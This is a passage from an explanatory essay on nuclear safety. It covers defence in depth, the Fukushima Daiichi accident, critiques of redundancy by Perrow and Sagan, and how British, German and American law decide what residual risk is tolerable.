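| 1 | Prevent failures and abnormal operation | High-quality materials in the pipes and vessel |
| 2 | Detect and correct abnormal operation | Monitoring systems that reveal a deviation early |
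| 3 | Control the accidents that the designers planned for | Diesel generators that start when the grid fails |
| 4 | Control a severe accident and limit its consequences | A filtered vent that relieves pressure in the containment |
| 5 | Limit the harm from a release | A plan to evacuate the neighbours |

A household boiler could have much the same arrangement: good welds, a second thermostat that cuts off the gas if the first one sticks, a relief valve, a strong boiler room, and a fire brigade.

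The levels include the physical barriers around the fuel, such as the metal tubes and the containment building, as well as the procedures, instruments and people that keep those barriers intact.

With several levels of protection, no single level has to be nearly perfect. For new plants, the IAEA expects accidents that require the level 3 safety systems to begin less than once in 100 reactor-years, and core damage to occur typically less than once in 100,000. At those limits, the protection in between may fail in one accident out of 1,000. Testers can check that rate with about 3,000 failure-free demands. If the level 4 equipment then prevents a large release in nine out of ten cases of core damage, the frequency of large releases falls to one in a million reactor-years, which no test could confirm directly. Multiplying the failure rates in this way is valid only if the levels fail independently.

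### Why the principle rules out an absolute claim

Every level after the first exists because the earlier ones may fail. According to the IAEA's advisers, designers assume that components, systems and people can all fail. The NRC's *Defense in depth* defines the principle as having enough layers that engineers do not rely exclusively on any one of them, "no matter how robust".

A designer who believed that a reactor's core could not melt would have no reason to provide a filtered vent or an evacuation plan. Providing them is therefore hard to reconcile with telling the public that the core cannot melt, although it does not prove that a meltdown is possible.

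The claim that any one level may fail, but that all of them cannot fail together, is still an absolute claim. It is harder to check than a claim about a single level because it concerns the combination. It also conflicts with level 5, since an evacuation plan is useful only if the first four levels have failed to contain the accident.

### Redundancy, diversity and separation

Engineers use several methods to stop one cause from disabling everything. One is redundancy, which means having more units than the job requires, such as two diesel generators where one would do. Redundancy protects well against random failures but does little against a fault that both units share. Even if only a small proportion of faults are shared, they can account for most double failures.

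Diversity means doing the same job in different ways. For example, a steam-driven pump keeps running when a bad batch of fuel stops the diesels. Physical separation keeps units apart by distance, placement or a wall, so that a fire in one room leaves the equipment in the next room working. Functional isolation stops faults from spreading through connections. A short circuit in the plant's ordinary controls, for instance, should not be able to reach the system that shuts the reactor down.

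Engineers want the units at each level to be independent of one another, and the levels to be independent too, but they cannot fully achieve this. According to the IAEA's 2024 guide, full independence of the levels "may be difficult to achieve", and the NEA says that complete independence may not be possible.

Some dependence between the levels of defence is unavoidable. A reactor has one vessel and one containment, and the same operators look after all the levels. Equipment at different levels may share cooling water or ventilation. People can also introduce the same mistake at several levels when they design, manufacture or maintain the parts. Sharing sometimes improves safety. For example, a rule of strict independence would forbid operators to use a power supply intended for core-melt accidents to prevent the melt. The IAEA allows this use, provided that the supply could still do its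 main job afterwards.

The IAEA therefore asks designers to look for every dependency, remove those they reasonably can and justify the rest. Its requirement is strictest for systems whose simultaneous failure would harm people. In their 1999 principles, the IAEA's advisers had already named fire, flooding and earthquakes as hazards that could damage several levels at once.

### Fukushima Daiichi, 11 March 2011

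Three of the six reactors at Fukushima Daiichi were running when a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck off the coast at 14:46. Sensors detected the shaking, and the control rods stopped the chain reaction in all three. The earthquake also cut all six power lines to the site, so the emergency generators started. The ground shook considerably harder than the designers had assumed, but the builders had left generous margins for earthquakes, and the IAEA's 2015 report on the accident found no indication that the shaking damaged the main safety features.

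The plant had no comparable margin for floods. The first tsunami wave arrived about 40 minutes after the earthquake, and the sea walls, designed for 5.5 metres, held it back. The second came about ten minutes later and reached 14 to 15 metres. It wrecked the shoreline pumps that supplied seawater for cooling, then flooded the buildings behind them, where many of the generators, electrical panels and batteries were on the lower floors.

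The plant had redundancy, with 13 emergency generators. It also had some diversity, because three of them were air-cooled and could run without the seawater pumps. All three seem to have survived the flood, but two were useless because they fed their power through switchgear in a basement that flooded. The third, which belonged to Unit 6 and stood in a separate building on higher ground, kept running.

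Units 1 to 5 had now lost all their ordinary alternating-current power. The designers had provided batteries to cope with this for eight hours. Within about 15 minutes, the flood also disabled the battery supply in Units 1, 2 and 4, and the operators could no longer read the water level or pressure in their reactors. They had no procedure for losing both alternating-current and battery power.

#### How the reactors lost their cooling

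Unit 1 had a cooling system that needed no pump. Steam from the reactor flowed through tubes in a tank of cold water, condensed and ran back by gravity. Shortly before the flood, the system was cooling the reactor so fast that the operators, following their procedures, closed a valve to pause it. Then the power failed. When they tried to restart the system almost three hours later, it did not work. Other valves, inside the containment, had probably closed automatically when they lost their control power. Closing is a sensible safe state when a pipe has burst, because it stops the leak, but this reactor needed the valves open for cooling.

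The remaining option was to pump in water with fire engines, but they could do this only if the reactor pressure was below about 8 times atmospheric pressure. In Unit 1 it was close to 70 times. The valves that could have lowered it needed electricity and compressed air, and the operators had neither. By the time water got in, about 12 hours after the tsunami, the core had melted and probably broken through the bottom of the vessel.

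| Reactor | Cooling after the flood | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | None that worked | Core damage after about 4 to 5 hours |
| Unit 2 | A steam-driven pump, for about 68 hours | Core began to melt after about 76 hours |
| Unit 3 | Two steam-driven pumps in turn, for about 34 hours | Core melted |
| Unit 5 | Pumps running on power from Unit 6 | No core damage |
| Unit 6 | Pumps running on its own air-cooled generator | No core damage |

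The pump in Unit 2 was designed to run for at least four hours with battery power for its controls, and it ran for nearly three days without that power. Unit 5 survived because a cable connection to Unit 6 had been installed almost ten years earlier as a precaution against severe accidents. Workers had it in use about 16 hours after the blackout. Similar cables joined Units 1 and 2, and Units 3 and 4, but neither reactor in either pair had power to share.

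#### Which levels failed

According to the IAEA, the flood made equipment fail at levels 1, 2 and 3 at the same time, and the level 4 measures were unavailable when the operators needed them. Some level 4 measures did work. Nitrogen in the containments prevented hydrogen from exploding there, but the hydrogen leaked into the surrounding buildings, and three of those exploded. Operators managed to vent the containments of Units 1 and 3, which released radioactive material, but both containments eventually failed. In Unit 2, the venting did not work.

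That left level 5. On the first evening, the authorities ordered people within 2 kilometres of the plant to leave, then widened the zone to 3 kilometres, then 10, and 20 by the following evening. The evacuation removed people from the worst of the danger, but it went badly for many hospital and nursing home patients. The government had planned to base such decisions on a computer forecast of radiation doses, which needed data that the plant could no longer supply. The government's local emergency centre was only 5 kilometres from the reactors, and the staff had to abandon it within days. Nobody had planned for a nuclear accident and a natural disaster at the same time, although an earthquake was an obvious potential cause of an accident at a Japanese reactor.

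Before the accident, TEPCO, the plant's owner, had made trial calculations with a newer model of offshore earthquakes and obtained flood levels similar to those of March 2011. It was still evaluating the results when the tsunami struck, and had added no protection in the meantime. The industry largely took the safety of its plants for granted. TEPCO could have installed watertight doors or put switchgear on an upper floor without first settling which model was right.

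#### What regulators required afterwards

Japan set up a new regulator in 2012, and its rules took effect the next year. The rules concentrate on the third and fourth levels, and on preventing one cause from disabling all the safety functions. Owners had to reassess the hazards from earthquakes, tsunamis, volcanic eruptions, tornadoes and forest fires. They had to protect against flooding and fire inside the plant, make the power supplies more reliable, and prepare for a melted core, a damaged containment and an aircraft crash. Each site needed an emergency response building.

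Other countries reported similar changes by 2014, including extra ways to cope with a long loss of power and cooling. The IAEA now wants new plants to have connections for portable pumps and generators that workers can bring from places the hazard has not reached. The NEA concludes that effective emergency arrangements remain essential however much owners strengthen the other levels of defence.

Portable equipment protects well against accidents the analysis missed because it works largely regardless of the cause. A fire engine can cool a reactor core after a flood, an earthquake or a maintenance error. But fire engines on site at Fukushima could not get water into Unit 1, so the connections and the valves that lower the pressure matter as much as the pumps.

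### When calculation and layers disagree

A regulator with a good PRA still has to decide how much defence in depth to require. In a paper attached to the advisory committee's 1999 letter, Sorensen, Apostolakis and colleagues gave names to two answers.

A structuralist keeps asking, "What if this barrier or safety feature fails?" The answers become requirements that a plant must meet, however unlikely the accident is calculated to be. Risk assessment is useful for measuring how good the layers are, but it cannot justify leaving out a main one. American regulation developed this way.

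A rationalist starts with numerical limits on risk, then uses a probabilistic risk assessment to show that the plant meets them. After that, the rationalist looks at the uncertainties, particularly what the model may have left out, and adds layers of protection to compensate. If the analysts can show that the uncertainty is small, few extra layers are necessary.

Structuralists and rationalists are both trying to deal with uncertainty, and for most equipment they reach the same decision. They disagree about the containment building, which a structuralist requires for every reactor. The committee pointed out that a rationalist could conceivably meet the limit on large early releases without one, if core damage were rare enough. They disagree about emergency plans in the same way. By 2026 the NRC had approved two Kairos reactors without a concrete dome, largely because of its confidence in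 their fuel. A rationalist can defend that decision if the data on the fuel are good enough, but a structuralist would still want to know what happens if the fuel fails.

They can also disagree about how strong a containment must be. The committee imagined a plant that suffers core damage once in 10,000 years and has a containment that fails in half of those accidents. Earlier studies suggested that such a plant would generally meet the NRC's goal for the risk of early deaths. A structuralist would still find it badly unbalanced, because it relies so heavily on preventing core damage. The committee proposed adding a limit on how uncertain the analysts' estimate of large early releases could be. If the estimate exceeded that limit, the owner would have to build a better containment or make releases so rare that the uncertainty mattered less.

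Fire protection is an example of how a rationalist would choose the layers. Analysts use experience to estimate how often fires start, but they have to guess what fraction would be big enough, and in the right place, to burn the cables of two backup systems at once. The committee therefore suggested strict controls and regular inspections where such fires could occur. It also suggested barriers against smoke, because the risk assessments of the time ignored it. A rationalist would be willing to relax such rules once the models improved, but a structuralist would probably keep them.

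The rationalists had reason to complain. The committee listed cases in which officials had used defence in depth to delay changes that the calculations seemed to support, including new rules for digital control systems. Engineers who asked "what if" about one barrier at a time had also missed some important accidents. In one, high-pressure water from the reactor enters pipes built for low pressure and bursts them outside the containment, so the same accident damages the core's cooling and bypasses the last barrier. Engineers recognised the importance of this accident only after they began using PRA.

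Sorensen and colleagues proposed a compromise in which regulators would keep the structuralist approach for the main lines of defence and use the rationalist one for the details below them. They expected the rationalist view to provide the better theoretical foundation once risk models could account for most of what matters.

The Fukushima accident is an argument for keeping the compromise between the rationalist and structuralist approaches. A rationalist adds layers in proportion to the uncertainty that analysts report, but the plant's vulnerability to flooding was missing from its safety analyses. An engineer using the structuralist method could have asked what would happen if the sea wall failed without needing to estimate a probability. But that method has no natural stopping point, because one can always ask what happens if the next layer fails too. It also works only if somebody asks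 the right question, and at Fukushima nobody with the power to act on it did so in time.

### Can more protection cause accidents?

The sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that adding layers could solve the problem. His book *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the accident at Three Mile Island, argues that some systems will have serious accidents however well people design and run them. These systems are complex, so small failures can combine in ways that nobody foresaw and that operators cannot understand at the time. They are also tightly coupled, so each step follows quickly from the one before, leaving little time to stop and think.

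Either property alone is manageable. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. A university is very complex, but a muddle in one department can go on for weeks before it harms another. A nuclear plant has both properties, and Perrow called accidents in such plants "normal", meaning that they follow from the nature of the system, even if they are rare. More safety equipment can increase the risk because it adds parts and connections. The zirconium plates that blocked the coolant at Fermi 1 are an example.

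Parts of the Fukushima accident fit this description, such as the valves in Unit 1 that closed because they had lost their control power. But the main cause, water running into a basement, was not a complex interaction, and an engineer could have predicted the result from a floor plan. Perrow's theory is also difficult to test, since he gave no accident rate and no way to measure complexity or coupling. An "inevitable" accident could happen once in a decade or once in a million years, and a regulator needs to know which.

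In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, the political scientist Scott Sagan (2004) made a more specific case against redundancy. After the attacks of September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan warned that adding guards could make the sites less secure, for three reasons.

One is that an extra unit can damage the others or introduce a fault that affects them all. Suppose a plant has *n* identical generators. Each fails to start with probability *q*, and each also has a small probability *c* of catching fire and disabling the rest. The chance of having no power is then roughly

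*P* ≈ *q*ⁿ + *nc*

The first term shrinks with every generator the owner adds, but the second grows. With *q* at 1 in 100 and *c* at 1 in 100,000 (both figures invented), the results are:

| Generators | Total failures per 100,000 demands |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,001 |
| 2 | 12 |
| 3 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 4.0 |

The third generator is worth having, but the fourth makes the plant less safe. A fire wall between the generators would improve safety more than either one, because it reduces *c*. With guards, the equivalent of the fire is a traitor, as when two of Indira Gandhi's bodyguards killed her in 1984.

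Sagan's second reason, social shirking, applies only to people. A guard who knows that four others are watching the gate may watch it less carefully, and an inspector may sign a form because two colleagues have to sign it after him. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) agrees that it is wrong to treat guards as technical components that have no effect on one another, and adds that the same problem arises wherever managers decide how many people to assign to a safety-critical task.

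The third is overcompensation, or taking greater risks because of the backup. The Space Shuttle's boosters had two rubber rings in each joint. On the night before Challenger's last flight, engineers at the manufacturer advised against launching in the cold. Managers overruled them, partly on the grounds that the second ring would seal the joint if the first did not, but the cold had stiffened both rings.

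Nuclear regulators are aware of the temptation to neglect one level of protection because others exist. The IAEA states that having many levels does not justify weakening one of them, and its advisers wrote that an owner may never use the other levels as a reason to keep running a plant while one is missing. These rules deal with the obvious cases, but they are less effective against a designer who, without saying so, is a little less careful about a pipe because a containment surrounds it.

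Sagan's argument does not establish how often redundancy does more harm than good. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system as managers added guards, and the results supported two of the three hypotheses. A simulation can show that an effect is possible under its assumptions, but not how common it is at real plants. Apostolakis, who helped introduce the structuralist and rationalist labels, thought that redundancy had little relevance to nuclear security. His *Redundancy and nuclear security* (2004) recommended a risk-informed approach to terrorism instead. For equipment, the evidence for some redundancy is very strong, since airliners regularly land safely after losing an engine. The benefit is more doubtful for a third or fourth backup, and for backups that share a room, a supplier or a supervisor.

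### Organisations that rarely fail

In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and others at Berkeley studied organisations that did dangerous, complicated work at speed but had few serious accidents, such as American aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres. By Perrow's reasoning, these organisations should have failed more often. The researchers called them high-reliability organisations.

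A carrier's flight deck is crowded with fuel, weapons and moving aircraft, and much of the crew is young and changes every few years. The crews cope by training constantly and watching one another's work. Authority normally follows rank, but in an emergency it passes to whoever knows most about the problem, and even a junior sailor can stop a landing. The research literature includes the story of a seaman who reported losing a tool on deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. The officers sent the aircraft already in the air to land elsewhere until the crew found the tool. The next day, the officers commended the seaman in front of the ship's company.

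Here redundancy among people seems to work because the crew treats checking a colleague as part of the job and does not punish people who admit mistakes. This counts against Sagan's point about shirking. The evidence is limited, though, because the researchers chose organisations with good records, so they could not easily tell which habits produced those records and which were merely present. An organisation can also have a good record through luck.

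Sagan had made that objection in an earlier book, *The Limits of Safety* (1993), about American nuclear weapons. No accident had ever caused a nuclear detonation, which looks like high reliability. But in the military's files he found a long series of near misses, some involving safety measures. From 1961, for example, the air force kept a bomber circling above its early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland, so the crew could report whether a loss of contact meant an attack or just a broken cable. In January 1968 a bomber on this duty caught fire and crashed on the ice a few miles from the base, with four hydrogen bombs on board. If the crash had destroyed the radar or set off one of the bombs, it could have looked very much like the attack that the aircraft was there to rule out.

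Carrier crews have another advantage over reactor operators. They land aircraft thousands of times a year, so they can learn from bad landings before one kills someone. Most reactor operators never see core damage, so they depend on simulators and drills, which cover only the accidents that somebody has thought to include. The operators at Fukushima Daiichi were trained and, by the IAEA's account, did all they could, often without knowing whether their families were alive. They saved Unit 5 by running a cable from Unit 6's generator. For Units 1 and 2, they had to start by searching the manuals for a way to restore power, because no exercise had covered the loss of both AC and DC power.

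## How much residual risk is tolerated, and who decides

An owner can nearly always add another layer of protection, so somebody has to decide when the remaining risk is small enough. Engineers can estimate how often a reactor will release radioactive material and how many people a release would harm. But no calculation can determine whether people should accept that risk, because the answer also depends on the reactor's purpose, who benefits from it, who lives near it and what would replace it.

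Two neighbours of a planned reactor may both believe that it will have a large radioactive release once in a million years. One will work at the plant and thinks the risk is trivial. The other will get no benefit from the plant, only more traffic, and would rather not have the risk. Neither is mistaken, and a better probabilistic risk assessment would not reduce their disagreement.

Comparisons with familiar risks do not settle how much risk is tolerable. The summary of the 1975 Reactor Safety Study compared reactor accidents with motor accidents, but drivers choose to drive and benefit from it directly. A person can consistently accept the larger risk of driving and object to the smaller risk from a reactor. The law therefore has to give the decision to someone, and Britain, Germany and the United States have done this in quite different ways.

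### Britain: gross disproportion

The British rule comes from coal mining. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to secure the roof and sides of every travelling road, an underground passage that miners use. CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), a case summary from a legal advice charity, calls this an absolute duty. An owner who breached it could escape liability only by proving that avoiding the breach had not been "reasonably practicable". When a miner died in a collapse on one of these roads, his widow sued the National Coal Board, which ran the nationalised mines, and the Court of Appeal had to decide what "reasonably practicable" meant.

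In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), Lord Justice Asquith said that an owner must weigh a risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it. The owner may leave out a safety measure only if there is "a gross disproportion between them", with the risk insignificant beside the sacrifice. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would let the owner refuse a measure as soon as its cost exceeded its benefit. Asquith's test requires the owner to keep spending well past that point, but not to do everything physically possible.

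Parliament used the same phrase in the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which covers nearly every employer. Engineers call the resulting standard ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable".

Taken alone, the test has no ceiling. A very dangerous factory could pass it if every improvement were ruinously expensive. After the long public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor, the inspector, Sir Frank Layfield, recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national safety regulator, publish the levels of risk it considered tolerable. The HSE did so for nuclear power stations in 1988 and for industry generally in 2001. Its figures are one person's chance of being killed in a year:

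| Annual risk of death | How the HSE regards it |
|---|---|
| Above 1 in 1,000 for a worker | Unacceptable, except in extraordinary circumstances |
| Above 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public | Unacceptable, except in extraordinary circumstances |
| Between these limits and 1 in a million | Tolerable only if it is ALARP |
| Below 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable |

The HSE took these figures from risks that people already lived with. One in 1,000 was roughly the risk in the most dangerous ordinary jobs, and one in 10,000 was close to the average chance of dying on the roads. The figures are guidelines for inspectors and duty holders, but the legal duty is still to do what is reasonably practicable.

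### A shut-off valve at a chemical plant

Suppose that an explosion at a chemical plant would kill 10 of its 50 workers, and that the owner expects one every 10,000 years. Each worker's annual risk is 1/10,000 × 10/50, or 1 in 50,000. This falls between the HSE's limits, so the owner has to consider improvements.

An automatic shut-off valve would make the explosion ten times rarer. The number of deaths it averts each year is

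10 × (1/10,000 − 1/100,000) = 0.0009

or 0.0225 over the 25 years the plant has left. British government departments value the prevention of one death at roughly £2 million, a figure based on what people say they would pay for small reductions in their own risk. Ignoring discounting, the valve is therefore worth 0.0225 × £2 million, or £45,000.

| Price of the valve | Cost divided by benefit | Decision |
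|---|---|---|
| £30,000 | 0.7 | Fit it |
| £100,000 | 2.2 | Probably fit it |
| £1 million | 22 | The owner may refuse |

The middle row is uncertain because the law has never set the ratio of cost to benefit at which a disproportion becomes gross. In its evidence to the Sizewell inquiry, the HSE suggested a ratio of up to 3 for risks to workers. For risks to the public, it suggested a ratio ranging from 2 when the risk is low to 10 when it is high.

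The calculation also depends heavily on the estimated frequency. If explosions actually happen once in 1,000 years, the valve is worth £450,000, and even the million-pound version costs 2.2 times the benefit. Errors of that size are common for rare accidents. This is a good reason to require gross disproportion, because an owner who is slightly too optimistic about the plant will still have to fit most of the worthwhile measures. Since the owner does the first calculation, the requirement also gives some protection against the temptation to skew the result.

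Most owners never do a cost-benefit calculation. The HSE expects them to follow recognised good practice first, and a detailed analysis matters mainly where the hazard is large or the technology is new.

### Germany: the limits of practical reason

German law started from stricter wording. Its Atomic Energy Act permits a nuclear licence only if the operator takes every precaution necessary in light of existing science and technology. In December 1972 officials granted the first construction permit for a fast breeder, a reactor designed to make more fuel than it consumes, at Kalkar near the Dutch border. The owner of a farm less than a mile away sued. A higher court thought parliament should have set more definite criteria for such a dangerous technology, and referred the question to the Constitutional Court.

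In *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), the German Constitutional Court upheld the Atomic Energy Act. The judges distinguished residual damage from residual risk. Officials may not license a plant on the understanding that it will do some damage, but they may license one even if nobody can exclude future damage with absolute certainty. The judges reasoned that anyone who demanded a law excluding every danger would misunderstand the limits of human knowledge, and that such a law would rule out almost any state approval of technology. They set the threshold at "practical reason". Accidents must be practically excluded according to the current state of science, and all citizens have to bear the uncertainty beyond that point as part of living in society.

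The German Constitutional Court reads the law as requiring the probability of an accident to be as low as possible, and lower the more serious the possible harm. If science shows that a precaution is necessary but nobody can yet build it, officials must refuse the licence. A British owner, by contrast, may argue that a measure is impracticable.

The judges also divided the decision between parliament and officials. Only parliament could decide whether Germany should use nuclear energy at all, and it "bears the political responsibility for the consequences". Officials would judge individual plants, because they can revise their requirements as knowledge improves. The judges thought rigid rules in a statute would go out of date and make plants less safe. Where the future of a technology was uncertain, they declined to substitute their own opinion, but they said parliament might have to reconsider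 if new developments cast doubt on its original decision.

The obvious weakness of "practical reason" is that it sets no numerical limit. A farmer can compare an estimated risk of 1 in 50,000 with the HSE's table, but he has no similar way to check whether a risk lies beyond practical reason. In the judgment's favour, a number fixed in 1978 would have depended on the risk assessments of the time, which analysts soon found incomplete.

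Builders finished the Kalkar reactor in the 1980s, but the state government withheld permission to run it, and it never operated. National policy later changed twice in a few months. Kersten (2012) describes how Chancellor Merkel announced a delay to the nuclear phase-out in late 2010, then restarted it after the Fukushima accident, with the last shutdown due at the end of 2022. The last three reactors closed in April 2023. Fukushima mostly changed how willing voters and politicians were to live with the remaining risk. It gave people reason to trust the calculations less, but it did not make German reactors any more likely to fail.

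Kersten asks whether Germany's nuclear phase-out ended residual nuclear risk. The phase-out removed the risk of a core melt in a German power reactor, but used fuel still needs safe storage, and neighbouring countries still run reactors.

### The United States: adequate protection

American law requires nuclear plants to provide "adequate protection to the health and safety of the public". The leading interpretation is *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987), decided by the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. The case concerned backfits, which are changes the NRC orders at plants it has already licensed. Under a 1985 rule, the NRC would order a backfit only if it increased safety substantially and the improvement justified the cost. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning group, argued that the NRC could never consider cost.

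The judges rejected that argument but struck down the rule because it left room for the NRC to consider cost where the American Atomic Energy Act forbids it. They read the Act as having two tiers. The NRC must decide what adequate protection requires without regard to cost, then impose it on every plant, even if the owner objects to the expense. The NRC may also demand improvements beyond that level, and may weigh their cost as strictly as it likes.

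The judges wrote that adequate protection "is not absolute protection" and will almost certainly leave some risk. They quoted the Supreme Court's 1980 observation that few people would call driving a car or breathing city air unsafe, though both carry risks. They also approved of a 1973 ruling by the NRC's predecessor that a plant "is no safer because it is needed".

In support, the D.C. Circuit cited a 1961 case about Fermi 1, a sodium-cooled reactor in Michigan where part of the fuel melted in 1966. Three unions had tried to stop its construction, arguing that officials would find it hard to refuse an operating licence once the company had spent a fortune building it. The Supreme Court replied that officials would have to ignore the investment, and that the company was building at its own risk.

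The NRC issued a clearer backfit rule in 1988. The same court upheld it in 1989, according to ELR's legal digest *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC*.

The first tier works much like the HSE's upper limits, since owners must meet both regardless of cost. Below that level, a British owner has to keep making improvements until the cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk, but an American owner with adequate protection does not have to do more unless the NRC orders it. The American system also depends heavily on the meaning of "adequate", which the judges said the NRC must define. Commissioners who privately think a measure is too expensive can call the existing protection adequate, and an outsider would struggle to prove that cost was the reason.

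The campaigners also objected to the NRC's method leaving out the money saved when a backfit prevents an accident, but the judges did not rule on this. In the British example, if the chemical plant is worth £20 million, the valve saves an expected £45,000 of plant as well as £45,000 worth of lives, so counting both would double the benefit.

### The 1986 safety goals

A year before the judgment, the NRC had published a policy statement on how safe a nuclear plant should be. Its goals are that nobody living near a plant should bear a significant additional risk, and that nuclear power should add little to the other risks of society. The NRC turned "little" into a number, one tenth of one per cent:

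| Risk to an average person | From other causes, per year | Nuclear limit (0.1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Early death from an accident, within about a mile of the plant | about 5 in 10,000 | 5 in 10 million |
| Death from cancer, within about 10 miles | about 2 in 1,000 | 2 in a million |

An engineer commenting on a recent rule complained that nobody could tell how these limits were derived. The arithmetic is simple, but the choice of 0.1% was a judgement, since nothing in physics or medicine would have ruled out 1% or 0.01%.

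Estimating deaths requires a full Level 3 risk assessment, so the NRC adopted targets that are easier to calculate as substitutes for the health limits. Core damage should happen less than once in 10,000 reactor-years, and a large early release less than once in 100,000. If such a release would kill one in twenty of the people living within a mile, the second target limits each person's risk of death to 1/100,000 × 1/20, or 5 in 10 million a year. Owners calculate that most American reactors have core damage frequencies well below the target.

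These goals are targets for the whole industry, and the NRC has never treated them as the definition of adequate protection. A plant that missed one would not automatically lose its licence.

### Part 53: the applicant proposes the measure

In 2026 the NRC chose not to write a number for tolerable risk into law. Its *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors* (2026), usually called Part 53, took effect on 29 April and offers companies an alternative to the older licensing rules, written with water-cooled reactors in mind.

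Part 53 does set a figure for the standard accidents that every designer must analyse. Under the NRC's *Safety criteria for design-basis accidents*, a person at the edge of the site must not receive more than 25 rem (250 millisieverts) in any two hours after the release begins. According to a footnote, this is a reference value for judging designs and does not mean that such a dose would be acceptable. One commenter found this hard to reconcile with official advice to shelter or evacuate people at 1 to 5 rem. The NRC (2026) replied that the figure is a design tool and only one of many requirements.

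For all other accidents, including very unlikely ones, a company must measure the plant's overall risk using "comprehensive risk metrics" and show that the plant meets a target for each. The company proposes the metrics and targets, but the NRC must find them acceptable, and they must provide "an appropriate level of safety". The 1986 health limits are acceptable but optional. Core damage frequency is another option, although it means little for a reactor that runs on molten fuel.

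One commenter wanted the NRC's requirement to include a set of numbers. Another warned that such a subjective requirement would make it harder to ensure that new reactors are as safe as existing ones. Developers complained that the NRC had needed years to agree on its own risk measures but expected a company to invent one in a single application. The NRC replied that flexibility suits designs that differ so much, and that "no single regulatory requirement governs whether a plant is 'safe enough.'"

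That reply is consistent with the law, since adequate protection has never been a single figure. But it gives someone living near the plant no figure to look up. The Breakthrough Institute's *Part 53*, by a group that favours nuclear power, predicts that most companies will default to the established benchmarks, which would become an unwritten standard. The NRC disagrees, and in August 2026 it published a draft guide, *Comprehensive Risk Metrics and Associated Risk Performance Objectives for Commercial Nuclear Plants*, describing approaches that its staff would accept.

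The company can estimate the risk with a probabilistic risk assessment, another systematic method, or a mixture of the two. The eCFR's *Design and Analysis Requirements* requires the company to update the analysis at least every five years while the plant operates.

Part 53 is much firmer about defence in depth. The safety analysis for those other accidents "may not exclusively rely upon a single engineered design feature", human action or procedure, "no matter how robust". Even an applicant who proved that a valve could never fail would still need something besides the valve. Several commenters wanted the NRC to delete this requirement as a leftover from older regulation. The NRC kept it because Part 53 drops most of the detailed equipment rules that used to guarantee several layers of protection. Without the requirement, a company might rely entirely on preventing accidents and do nothing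 to limit their consequences.

The NRC says that the provision still allows a company to take credit for inherent characteristics, such as fuel that withstands great heat. One commenter asked the NRC not to let companies rely on these alone unless tests showed them to be at least as reliable as engineered equipment. The NRC agreed that such credit should have limits and pointed out that companies must support each characteristic with analysis, tests, a prototype or operating experience, but it did not change the text. How much additional protection a reactor with very good fuel needs will therefore depend on decisions about individual applications.

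### Changes under Executive Order 14300

President Trump signed Executive Order 14300 on 23 May 2025, directing the NRC to license reactors faster. Several rules followed Part 53 in 2026. In October, the NRC completed the one that amends it directly, which lets companies use evidence from demonstration reactors authorised by the Department of Energy or the Department of War. According to the NRC's announcement, reproduced in Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026), applicants must still meet all NRC requirements and identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety. Allowing this evidence is sensible as long as reviewers examine those differences closely. For example, a small reactor in the Idaho desert can supply good data on fuel and pumps, but not on flooding at a site beside a river.

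Other changes affect who examines the evidence. A rule of 30 October set up three tracks for hearings in which members of the public contest a licence. Newsroom America reports that the NRC aims to finish most of these hearings in about a year and the simplest in about six months. In November the NRC narrowed its independent advisory committee's work to safety-significant issues, including those involving "truly novel or noteworthy" technology, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The committee's chairman supported the change.

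Concentrating experts on new designs is reasonable, and NuScale's boron problem, which the committee helped uncover, would presumably still qualify for review. But somebody has to decide which issues are significant before the committee reviews them. Only eight months earlier, in its response on Part 53, the NRC had mentioned the committee's reviews as a way to catch accident sequences that others had missed.

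In July the NRC proposed a 553-page revision of its licensing rules. Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, calls it possibly the most consequential in a generation. In September the NRC proposed a broad overhaul of licensing and oversight, according to Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs*.

### People who never agreed to the risk

All these systems let officials impose a risk on people who have not consented to it. The farmer at Kalkar did not agree to live beside a fast breeder reactor, and he would have gained no more from its electricity than somebody in Munich.

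But if every neighbour had a veto, nobody could build a power station, a motorway or a chemical plant. The neighbours would still face risk, because an older coal plant might keep running instead, and they never consented to its smoke. A vote in parliament is the usual substitute for unanimous consent, and the Kalkar judges relied on it when they left the basic decision to parliament. The HSE also makes some allowance for consent. Its limit for the public is ten times stricter than its limit for workers, who are paid for the job and can leave it.

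These answers are weaker for people who have no vote, such as those across a border or not yet born. They also assume that voters know what risk they are accepting. A parliament that approves a reactor after hearing that it cannot melt down has not agreed to the risk of a meltdown. An absolute safety claim therefore removes the justification for imposing the residual risk.

### Averages and catastrophes

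The American health limits apply to an average person near the plant, so they do not become stricter as the population grows. At the cancer limit, a plant with 10,000 people within 10 miles would cause an average of one death every 50 years. A plant with a million people nearby could cause two a year. An average of two deaths a year could also come from one accident every 10,000 years that kills 20,000 people.

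Regulators can deal with this by setting a separate limit for large accidents. The HSE considers an accident that kills 50 or more people intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. The Kalkar judgment has a similar aim but does not specify how quickly the probability must fall as the harm increases. Suppose an accident killing 10 people is allowed once in 10,000 years. If the allowed probability falls in proportion as deaths rise, an accident killing 1,000 is allowed once in a million years, and both cause the same average number of deaths per year. A regulator who considers one accident killing 1,000 people worse than 100 accidents killing 10 each would want the larger accident to be rarer still, perhaps once in 100 million years.

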